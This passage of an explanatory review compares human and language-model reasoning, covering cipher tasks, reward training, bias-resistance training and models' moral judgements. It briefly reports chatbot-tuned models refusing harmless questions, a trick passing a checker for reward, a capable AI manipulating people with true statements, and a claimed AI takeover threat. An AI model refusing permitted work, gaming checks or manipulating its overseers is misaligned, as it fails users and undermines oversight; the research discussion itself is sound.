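McCoy and colleagues did not test people, so this comparison is partly a guess. They expect familiarity and probability to affect people too, but less strongly. Some of the errors may be human-like. People often interpret "the mother gave the candle the daughter" as if the candle went to the daughter, so they might also write "own" for "owl".

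Inheritance does not easily explain the pattern across shifts, since the training text would have to show people decoding a shift of 3 but failing at a shift of 2. The pattern better fits the shared-constraints explanation, in which a learner with limited data relies on what is common. But what is common in a model's training data differs from what is common in a person's experience, so the same kind of limit can produce different errors.

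The experiments do not isolate next-word prediction as the cause, because all the models had also gone through later training. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of learning from text would probably have similar effects. More broadly, they argue that tests designed for people can make models look more human than they are. Often only one of many possible answers is right, and these tests mainly detect the mistakes that people make.

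### Decoding one letter at a time

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had models decode seven-letter words in shift ciphers, one letter at a time. GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts without written steps and averaged 32% with them. It was nearly perfect when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, so it could do the arithmetic the cipher requires.

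Part of the pattern looked like error-prone calculation. Accuracy fell as the shift grew, then rose again for shifts of 20 to 25, as it would if the models sometimes counted forwards (moving one place forward undoes a shift of 25). But accuracy also jumped at 13, the shift that takes the most steps even when counting in the shorter direction. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% on nonsense words such as "xcbrouw" to 70% on common words such as "mariner".

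That range may come from a modest difference at each step. If a model decodes each letter correctly with probability a, independently of the others, it gets all seven letters right with probability a⁷. Word accuracies of 26% and 70% correspond to about 82% and 95% per letter.

### What changed with reasoning models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a preview version of OpenAI's o1 some of the same tasks, as an early test of whether training for reasoning removes these effects. Most of the gap between common and rare versions of the tasks disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100% when it combined the first letters of words and 99.9% when it combined the second letters.

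The gap came back on harder problems. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was a likely sentence, but did better with 13 when the answer was less likely.

The likelihood of the answer still had a large effect on o1, whose accuracy on the cipher task ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more thinking tokens when the answer was unlikely, and it used many more on the rare cipher than on the common one, even where its accuracy on the two was nearly the same. McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the effect of likelihood: each written step is still predicted text, and a model that compares several lines of reasoning may favour the one with the most plausible result.

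Later tests cover only parts of this experiment. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) used all 25 shifts to test a method for writing prompts. When asked only to reason step by step, GPT-4o decoded 79.5% of the words, and the reasoning model o3-mini decoded 93.6% at its lowest setting and 98.4% at its highest. All the words came from the most likely group, so the results do not show whether the gap between likely and unlikely answers has closed. Both models predate 2026.

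Other ciphers were still hard for models in 2025. *CipherBank* (2025) found that no model did well on all of its ciphers and that models often made errors when decoding names. The errors on names fit the earlier results, since names are hard to predict from the surrounding text. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on natural text with a shift of 12 was 36%, 11% or zero, depending on the test setting.

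Repeating the o1 test on 2026 models would require jumbled sentences, rare shifts, and problems hard enough that the models still make mistakes. The convergence explanation predicts that the gaps will close as models become more certain of the rule. A gap that remained at the same level of overall accuracy would suggest that learning to predict text has a lasting effect on the models.

### Reward without human solutions

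Training with rewards for checkable answers changes the model's task, because a likely but wrong answer gets no reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek that later appeared in Nature, describes an unusually pure example of this training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The developers started with a model that had only been pretrained, with no instruction tuning, and gave it no human-written reasoning to copy. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the reward came entirely from fixed rules. A program compared the model's answers with the correct ones or ran its code, and another rule rewarded it for separating its reasoning from its answer in the required format.

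For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts. In simplified form, the training adjusts each attempt's probability according to

reward of the attempt − average reward of the group

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the average reward is 0.25. Each attempt's score is its reward minus that average. The correct attempts score +0.75 and become more likely, while the others score −0.25 and become less likely. The content of the reasoning doesn't directly affect the score.

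DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. Its reasoning became much longer, and it more often checked earlier steps or tried another approach. The developers highlighted one example in which it stopped partway through a solution to reconsider it.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B did not change approach more often when they were more uncertain, as measured by the entropy of their output. If changes of approach were a response to doubt, they should have been more common then. The study did not test DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so it does not settle what happened in that model, but it is a reason not to read a written "wait" as a sign of insight, or as evidence that the model discovered how people think through a hard problem.

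DeepSeek-R1-Zero is also not a clean test of reasoning without human influence, because its pretraining text presumably included many worked solutions and discussions in which people correct themselves. Reward can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one. If all 16 fail, they get the same score and the accuracy reward gives no training signal. Pretraining therefore had to make the first successful attempts possible, and the model may have picked up the habit of checking its attempts from human text too.

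The board game Go offers a cleaner example. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero entirely on games against itself, without any human games. It rediscovered many sequences that human players had developed over centuries, and later favored some that were new to them. So it reached many of the same good moves as people without copying them. Its order of learning was different, and it understood "ladders", a long capturing pattern that people learn as beginners, only late in training. But Go has exact rules and a definite winner, which most everyday reasoning lacks.

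### Training models to ignore the crowd

Reward can also target a specific bias. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the questions included invented claims about consensus, such as "90% of people choose X". The claims supported the right answer half the time and a wrong answer the other half, so following them was no better than guessing. The researchers rewarded correct answers, with a bonus for resisting a wrong claim and a penalty for following one. They gave no bonus for agreeing with a correct claim.

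They compared this training with imitation, in which a model learns from examples of correct reasoning on questions with the same kind of claim. The models then also faced claims from authority ("Research shows X is correct"), which had not appeared in training. Every test question had two options. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on 246 validation questions:

| | No claim | Consensus right | Consensus wrong | Authority right | Authority wrong |
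|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.2% | 71.3% | 63.3% | 69.5% | 60.5% |
| Imitation | 75.4% | 76.4% | 72.4% | 81.3% | 60.2% |
| Reward | 80.8% | 78.3% | 68.7% | 89.4% | 74.0% |

Imitation did slightly better against wrong claims of the kind used in training, but did not help against wrong claims from authority. Reward training raised accuracy against wrong claims from authority by 13.5 points. Wang and colleagues report that, on a separate test with new subjects, reward training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy against misleading claims from 70.1% to 83.3%.

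However, a model can become more accurate and still be influenced by the claims. Before reward training, Qwen3-4B scored 9 points higher when the authority's claim was right than when it was wrong. After training, the difference was 15 points, so on this measure the claims mattered at least as much. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the difference fell from about 9 points to zero. With so few questions, some of these changes could be due to chance.

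Some of the gain may also have come from learning the answer format, which was rewarded separately. With only an instruction to resist bias, Qwen3-4B scored 40.9% on questions without a claim. That is worse than guessing between two options, which suggests some answers were unusable.

Wang and colleagues say that their reward leaves the model no reason to use the claim. For questions with two options, this is true only if the penalties are balanced. Let a correct answer earn 1, let g be both the bonus for resisting a wrong claim and the penalty for following it, and let h be the penalty for rejecting a correct claim. A model that has no idea of the answer earns, on average,

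- ½ × (1 − g) by following the claim
- ½ × (1 + g − h) by going against it

These are equal only if h = 2g. Otherwise, an unsure model does better by always following the claim or always opposing it.

Ignoring the majority is also correct only when its answer is uninformative. If the majority is right 80% of the time and a model's own judgement is right 70% of the time, independently, the model should side with the majority when they disagree. The reward made models better suited to questions on which the majority does no better than chance. Whether the resulting habit is rational elsewhere depends on how closely other settings match that assumption, as with the rarity of features in the card task.

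### The strongest case for convergence

The argument for convergence depends only on a reliable checker and a model that sometimes gets the right answer, so it applies even to models that start with human habits. Reward makes correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely, even when the fallacy behind an incorrect answer is common in human writing or sounds convincing. Two models with different pretraining, or a model and a mathematician, should therefore come to agree on the answers because the same standard applies to both.

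The formula that showed how preference training can exaggerate raters' errors also shows how strong this pressure can be. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one nothing, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/τ), where τ is again the strength of the penalty for change. Suppose a model starts with 20% correct answers to a question, 60% human-like errors and 20% other errors. If τ is 0.25, the odds rise by a factor of about 55:

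| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 93.2% |
| Human-like errors | 60% | 5.1% |
| Other errors | 20% | 1.7% |
| Human-like share of errors | 75% | 75% |

Reward training nearly eliminates human-like errors, but their share of the remaining errors stays the same because all wrong answers earn the same reward. Convergence can therefore explain a model's correct answers, while inheritance or a shared procedure explains its remaining errors. The two explanations conflict only when they are applied to the same answers.

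How well reward training promotes correct reasoning depends on the checker. If the answer key is wrong, reward pushes the model towards the mistake. A trick that passes the test receives the same reward as sound reasoning. As with the card task, agreement with the answer key does not show that the standard behind it is right.

### Mathematics as evidence

Mathematics has the best checkers. A formal proof is written in an exact language, so a program such as Lean can verify that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. An argument with a gap fails, however persuasive it is. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned by searching for proofs that Lean would accept, solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

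A checked proof of a new theorem is stronger evidence for convergence than a correct answer to a textbook problem, because the model cannot have copied a proof that did not exist, though it may have learned its techniques from people. But Lean verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement means what the mathematicians intended, and people translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof.

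Tests that check only the final answer provide weaker evidence than checked proofs, which also show that a valid argument leads to the answer. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses difficult problems whose answers a program can verify, and its Tier 4 is meant to be research-level. Keeping problems unpublished makes it less likely that a model succeeds by recalling the answers. But a model could still find the right number by noticing a pattern in small cases, without being able to prove that the pattern continues.

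Neither result shows that the model reached its answer as a person would. One person can calculate 25 × 16 as 25 × 4 × 4 and another as 20 × 16 + 5 × 16, and both will get 400. When training rewards only the correct answer, any method that reliably produces it earns the same reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero often mixed languages and wrote reasoning that was hard to read, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to its multilingual pretraining.

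The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, reasons more readably partly because it learned to imitate examples. Its developers first trained it on thousands of examples of what they call a "conversational, human-aligned thinking process", then rewarded it for keeping to one language. The resemblance between its written reasoning and a person's is therefore poor evidence for convergence. Its correct answers are better evidence, because the reward for them did not depend on sounding human.

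### Where there is no checker

Rewarding correct answers to checkable questions could improve other kinds of reasoning by teaching general habits, such as looking for counterexamples or testing an answer before giving it. Wang and colleagues' results with authority claims show that some gains extend to a new kind of misleading cue. But all their questions had answer keys, so the study doesn't show whether such gains occur when nobody can say which answer is right.

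The evidence from everyday judgements is mixed. Models trained for mathematics chose between gambles more like an agent that maximises average payoffs, while reasoning models in Kraishan's experiments remained susceptible to anchoring. Models can also apply habits learned from mathematics where those habits are unsuitable, such as in gambles with life-changing sums.

Developers also change the reward when they train models on tasks outside mathematics and code. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes a final stage of DeepSeek-R1's training that covered all kinds of requests and added a reward model based on people's preferences. On requests without a checkable answer, the model was rewarded for responses people were likely to prefer, so a convincing fallacy could earn a reward again.

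Researchers could separate these influences by saving a model after each training stage and testing every version on the same problems, some similar to the mathematics in its training and others very different. If rewards for checkable answers teach general reasoning, the model should make fewer human-like errors on both kinds of problem before it is trained on any human ratings. If it improves only on problems similar to its training, it has learned to satisfy particular checkers.

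## Moral and philosophical reasoning without an answer key

No program can check whether someone ought to report a dishonest employer, and philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers independent of human judgement. *Position* (2026), a paper about evaluating models' moral reasoning, distinguishes whether a model reflects people's values from whether it identifies the relevant moral principles and applies them correctly. Most existing tests measure only the first, so a model could score well by copying people's moral mistakes.

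### A stronger preference for inaction

People often judge harm they cause by acting to be worse than equal harm they allow by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that language models show a stronger omission bias than people do.

Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025) describes four studies. The first compared 285 people from a representative US sample with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Participants and models responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide, and nine problems in which self-interest conflicted with the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought. On the dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did,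 even when acting would help more people, and whether or not the action broke a moral rule.

The effect was largest on questions about helping others. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people. On these figures, nearly all of the models' greater altruism overall came from cases where altruism required no change.

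A preference for inaction isn't always a mistake. Many philosophers think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, which would explain why a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. A chatbot that knows little about the person asking may also have reason to advise against drastic steps. But the distinction between causing and allowing harm can't fully justify the models' answers, because they preferred inaction even when acting broke no rule.

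Simple copying does not easily explain a bias larger than the human one. If 60% of people favour inaction, a model that reproduced their answers in the same proportions would favour it 60% of the time. The inheritance explanation therefore needs a second step that amplifies the bias. A model that always gave the most common answer would favour inaction every time, and preference training can exaggerate raters' leanings. But both steps need a human leaning to start from. On the questions about helping others, the participants had no clear leaning towards inaction, yet the models had a very strong one.

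### Saying "no" to both questions

Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call rather than help? Both questions pose the same choice, so anyone who answers "no" to the first should answer "yes" to the second, but models tended to answer "no" to both.

Let y₁ be the share of "yes" answers to the question about leaving, and y₂ the share for the question about staying. Leaving and staying are the only options, so consistency requires

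y₁ + y₂ = 1

If a hypothetical model says "yes" to leaving 30% of the time and "yes" to staying 50% of the time, the two rates total 80%. The 20 points missing from 100% measure its bias towards answering "no". The 20-point difference between the two rates measures its preference for staying, which may be reasonable.

Moral views differ on whether to leave the meeting, but nearly all include this consistency rule, because rewording the question doesn't change what you do, who benefits or which promises you keep. Someone might disapprove of both options in a tragic dilemma, but they still have to do one or the other.

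Cheung and colleagues tested this rule with everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper made an exception for GPT-4o, so the effect may not have been equally clear in every model.

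Copying explains this bias even less easily, because people who answer surveys tend to lean towards "yes". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that this effect is about 10% in people. He asked five models about legal texts and concluded that, in English, they lean towards "no" whether it means agreeing or disagreeing. But his published counts suggest that four of the five said "yes" too often, as people do. The shares of "yes" answers to "do you agree?" and "do you disagree?" should add up to 100%. They add up to 98% for GPT-4o, but to between 120% and 130% for the other four models.

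Braun instead compared the "no" answers with choices of the second option in a neutral version of each question. If the models favoured whichever option came first in the neutral version, they would look biased towards "no" in the yes-or-no version.

### What the answer "no" consists of

A model's "no" to a moral question can reflect disapproval, a bias towards the word itself, or a bias towards its place in the list of answers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these influences in ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 established dilemmas. Huang varied whether the question asked if the model approved of an action or opposed it, which answer came first, and whether the answers were words or neutral labels such as A and B.

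Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking had a shift of −0.91 towards "no" on a scale from −1 to 1. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21. When the answers were neutral labels, the model had no clear preference for rejecting what the question proposed. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no shift between "yes" and "no" when it answered without reasoning, but with neutral labels it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition, with a strength of 0.42. That seems more like the human habit of agreeing with survey questions, although Huang did not test people.

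With reasoning, Sonnet 4.5's shift was 0.70 closer to zero, but Luna's tendency to affirm fell only from 0.42 to 0.22 as its reasoning effort rose. Newer models were not consistently less biased than older ones.

Beneath these effects, each model had a fairly stable view of each dilemma. Huang asked the models to state a decision in their own words and had two other models classify the replies. The two agreed on 99.3% of them, and the decisions correlated strongly with the models' ratings of the same actions on numerical scales (a median of 0.87). The wording mattered most when a model was nearly undecided. In Huang's model of this, the probability of endorsing an action under two opposite wordings is

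P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

where θ is the strength of the model's own view, m is the pull of the wording, and s measures how gradually its answers change as its view gets stronger. Suppose that m and s are both 0.2. If the model has no view (θ = 0), it endorses the action 73% of the time with one wording and 27% with the other. If θ is 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%.

The yes-no effect therefore looks mostly like a fault in how a model reports its judgement, which fits surface resemblance better than inheritance. The effect also makes a model's answer to a single question unreliable evidence of its values. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements did not hold up.

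### What chatbot tuning adds

In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot had strong omission and yes-no biases. The pretrained version had neither bias, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments.

Centaur is the most informative of the three because it had learned to predict people's choices, whereas the pretrained model may have answered at random. Its results suggest that the biases come from the kind of tuning chatbots receive, not from tuning in general. Maier, one of the researchers, blames attempts to match the company's and its users' ideas of how a chatbot should behave.

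People may judge a chatbot's reply by a different standard from the one they use for their own decisions. If raters prefer cautious replies to risky requests, a model could learn to say "no" to harmless questions too. Its answers would then reflect the raters' preferences about replies rather than their moral judgement. Nobody has tested this directly, and the comparison covers only one family of models, with several kinds of chatbot training combined.

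### Similar verdicts and different reasons

A model may reach the same verdict as a person for different reasons. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Haas and colleagues call one version of this the facsimile problem, in which it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training text.

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, studied a similar problem with judgements of credibility. They asked six models to rate 2,286 news sites and compared the ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company whose experts assess news outlets. The models identified 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable. Some did nearly as well with only the web address. On a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect, GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 with the home page and 0.77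 without it. In a further test, people and models followed the same procedure but prioritised different criteria.

Loru and colleagues suggest that the models rely on associations between words instead of applying standards of reliability. The models can rate news outlets well from a web address alone, but that doesn't prove the claim, since a person who knows a newspaper's reputation can also rate it without opening it.

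Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the researchers, goes much further in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. He says that models often match people's answers without reasoning as people do, and that they cannot represent truth at all. When 50 people and six models justified their credibility ratings, he reports, people referred to facts and experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language. But a model's written reasons don't reliably show how it reached its answer, and people also invent reasons after they have decided. His claim that models cannot represent truth is hard to reconcile with the steering experiments on syllogisms, which reversed most of the models' judgements about what was true.

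Models' moral justifications also differ from most people's. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the justifications of 13 models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Most adults argue from the middle stages, appealing to social approval or the law. The models overwhelmingly used the language of the last two stages, regardless of their size or the prompt, and some chose actions that did not match their justifications. The paper suggests that later training taught them to sound morally mature, but does not prove that it did.

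In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that such doubts have gone too far. They used dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis should cover. Three leading models covered 68% to 72% of these points when they discussed the dilemmas freely, but 84% to 89% when Zhu and Lazar asked them for lists like the philosophers'. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, still covered 81%. Models can clearly identify the considerations that people raise. But if such a small model does almost as well as the leading ones, the test is probably a poor measure of how well they weigh those considerations against one another.

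Finding the relevant considerations is also harder outside a test. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) reports that models generally did better than non-experts on standard short cases, which already highlight the morally important details. It argues that such tests may greatly overestimate models' abilities, because in real situations someone first has to find those details among irrelevant ones.

### Extending concepts to unfamiliar cases

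Two reasoners who agree on every familiar case can still disagree about a new one. Suppose one AI system understands honesty as never stating anything false, and another as never trying to create a false belief. In ordinary conversation they would behave almost identically. But a system that could predict exactly how each listener would react might mislead people using only true sentences, which the first system would consider honest and the second would not.

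In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees extending concepts to unfamiliar cases as one of philosophy's main tasks. Philosophers test an account of knowledge or right action on strange examples, using the method of mutual adjustment that Goodman described. Carlsmith compares this with out-of-distribution generalisation, the machine learning problem of handling inputs unlike those in a system's training.

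He gives several reasons why this matters for AI. Developers can train a system only in safe situations, but it has to behave safely the first time it is in a dangerous one. AI may also change the world so much that people need help applying their own concepts to it. And a system that guides its behaviour by ideas such as honesty will face decisions that no person has had to make.

Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example. Brainwashing is clearly wrong, but it is less clear whether using emotional language is persuasion or manipulation. A highly capable system could predict people's reactions so well that it would face such borderline cases constantly. It could not always ask for guidance, because people might not understand the situation or there might not be time. Even asking could be manipulation if the system knew that explaining the choice one way would lead people to answer "yes" and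 another way "no".

There may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts. Carlsmith's example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People with different values may disagree, but so may people who start from the same values and develop them differently. People can still care about extending their concepts in their own way, even if they can't explain what that way is. Carlsmith therefore writes of "human-like" philosophy rather than just "correct" philosophy. He thinks teaching it to an AI may be less like teaching mathematics and more like raising someone in a culture.

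### If the standard is objective, or if it is human

If moral questions have objective answers, more capable models may come to agree on them, as they do on mathematical problems. Their agreement with people would then be convergence on those answers. This is less certain than in mathematics because no checker can reward the right answers. A model could also work out what is right without being disposed to act on it. Carlsmith similarly says that advanced systems will probably be able to do human-like philosophy, and that the main difficulty is getting them to do it.

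Some evidence might suggest that models converge on one moral theory. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini for advice on two dilemmas, 1,000 times each. In both dilemmas, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. The intervention in the first is pulling a lever that sends the trolley towards one person, and in the second it is pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

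| | Said to pull the lever | Said to push the man |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 99.2% | 40.1% |

The o1-mini answers fit utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, much better than GPT-4o's. But the two models differ in more than reasoning, and the answers might change if the dilemmas were worded differently. In Huang's experiments, Claude Opus 5's views on the dilemmas barely changed at its highest reasoning setting. Even if all models became more utilitarian, that would not show that utilitarianism is true, because they might have learned to treat moral problems as calculations.

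If the right answer instead depends on human dispositions, a correct extension of a concept is one that people would accept after careful reflection. An AI system may have to share some human quirks to find it, because a system without them could agree with people on every familiar case and still disagree on a new one. Those quirks would then be part of what makes its answers correct, so "biased" would not always mean "incorrect".

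Even on this view, people can be biased, because they would give up some of their habits if they thought carefully about them. Saying "no" to both questions about the roommate is an error on either view. Omission bias is a harder case, since even after long reflection some people still think causing harm is worse than allowing it and others do not. As Carlsmith notes, different people might extend the same concept differently even after reflection, so there may be no single human standard.

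Human quirks can also be mistakes that an AI system should help correct. Many people once defended slavery, and a system that faithfully extended their moral ideas might have extended the mistake. A defender of the human standard can reply that people rejected slavery partly by applying other beliefs they already held, such as that suffering matters. That reply works only if human reflection tends to correct such mistakes, and someone who believes in objective moral truth will want to know why we should expect it to.

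In an earlier essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that AI systems can be safe without human-like motives. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems will develop strange desires and take over the world to satisfy them. Carlsmith replies that developers need a system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, even if its reasons for refusing are quite alien and developers wouldn't trust its values to shape the whole future. He compares this with image-recognition software, which is reliable enough to be useful even though it misidentifies some altered pictures that would never fool a person.

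He does not think this makes alien motives safe. They are harder to predict in new situations, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on them to restrain systems that are smarter than people.

The two essays are compatible because they concern different decisions. A system doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognise that killing people or lying about its motives is forbidden. Carlsmith suggests first building systems that avoid such obvious wrongs, then using them to study the cases that require a more human way of thinking. He worries that the problem of manipulation can't be left until then, because those first systems will already be able to manipulate the researchers who work with them.
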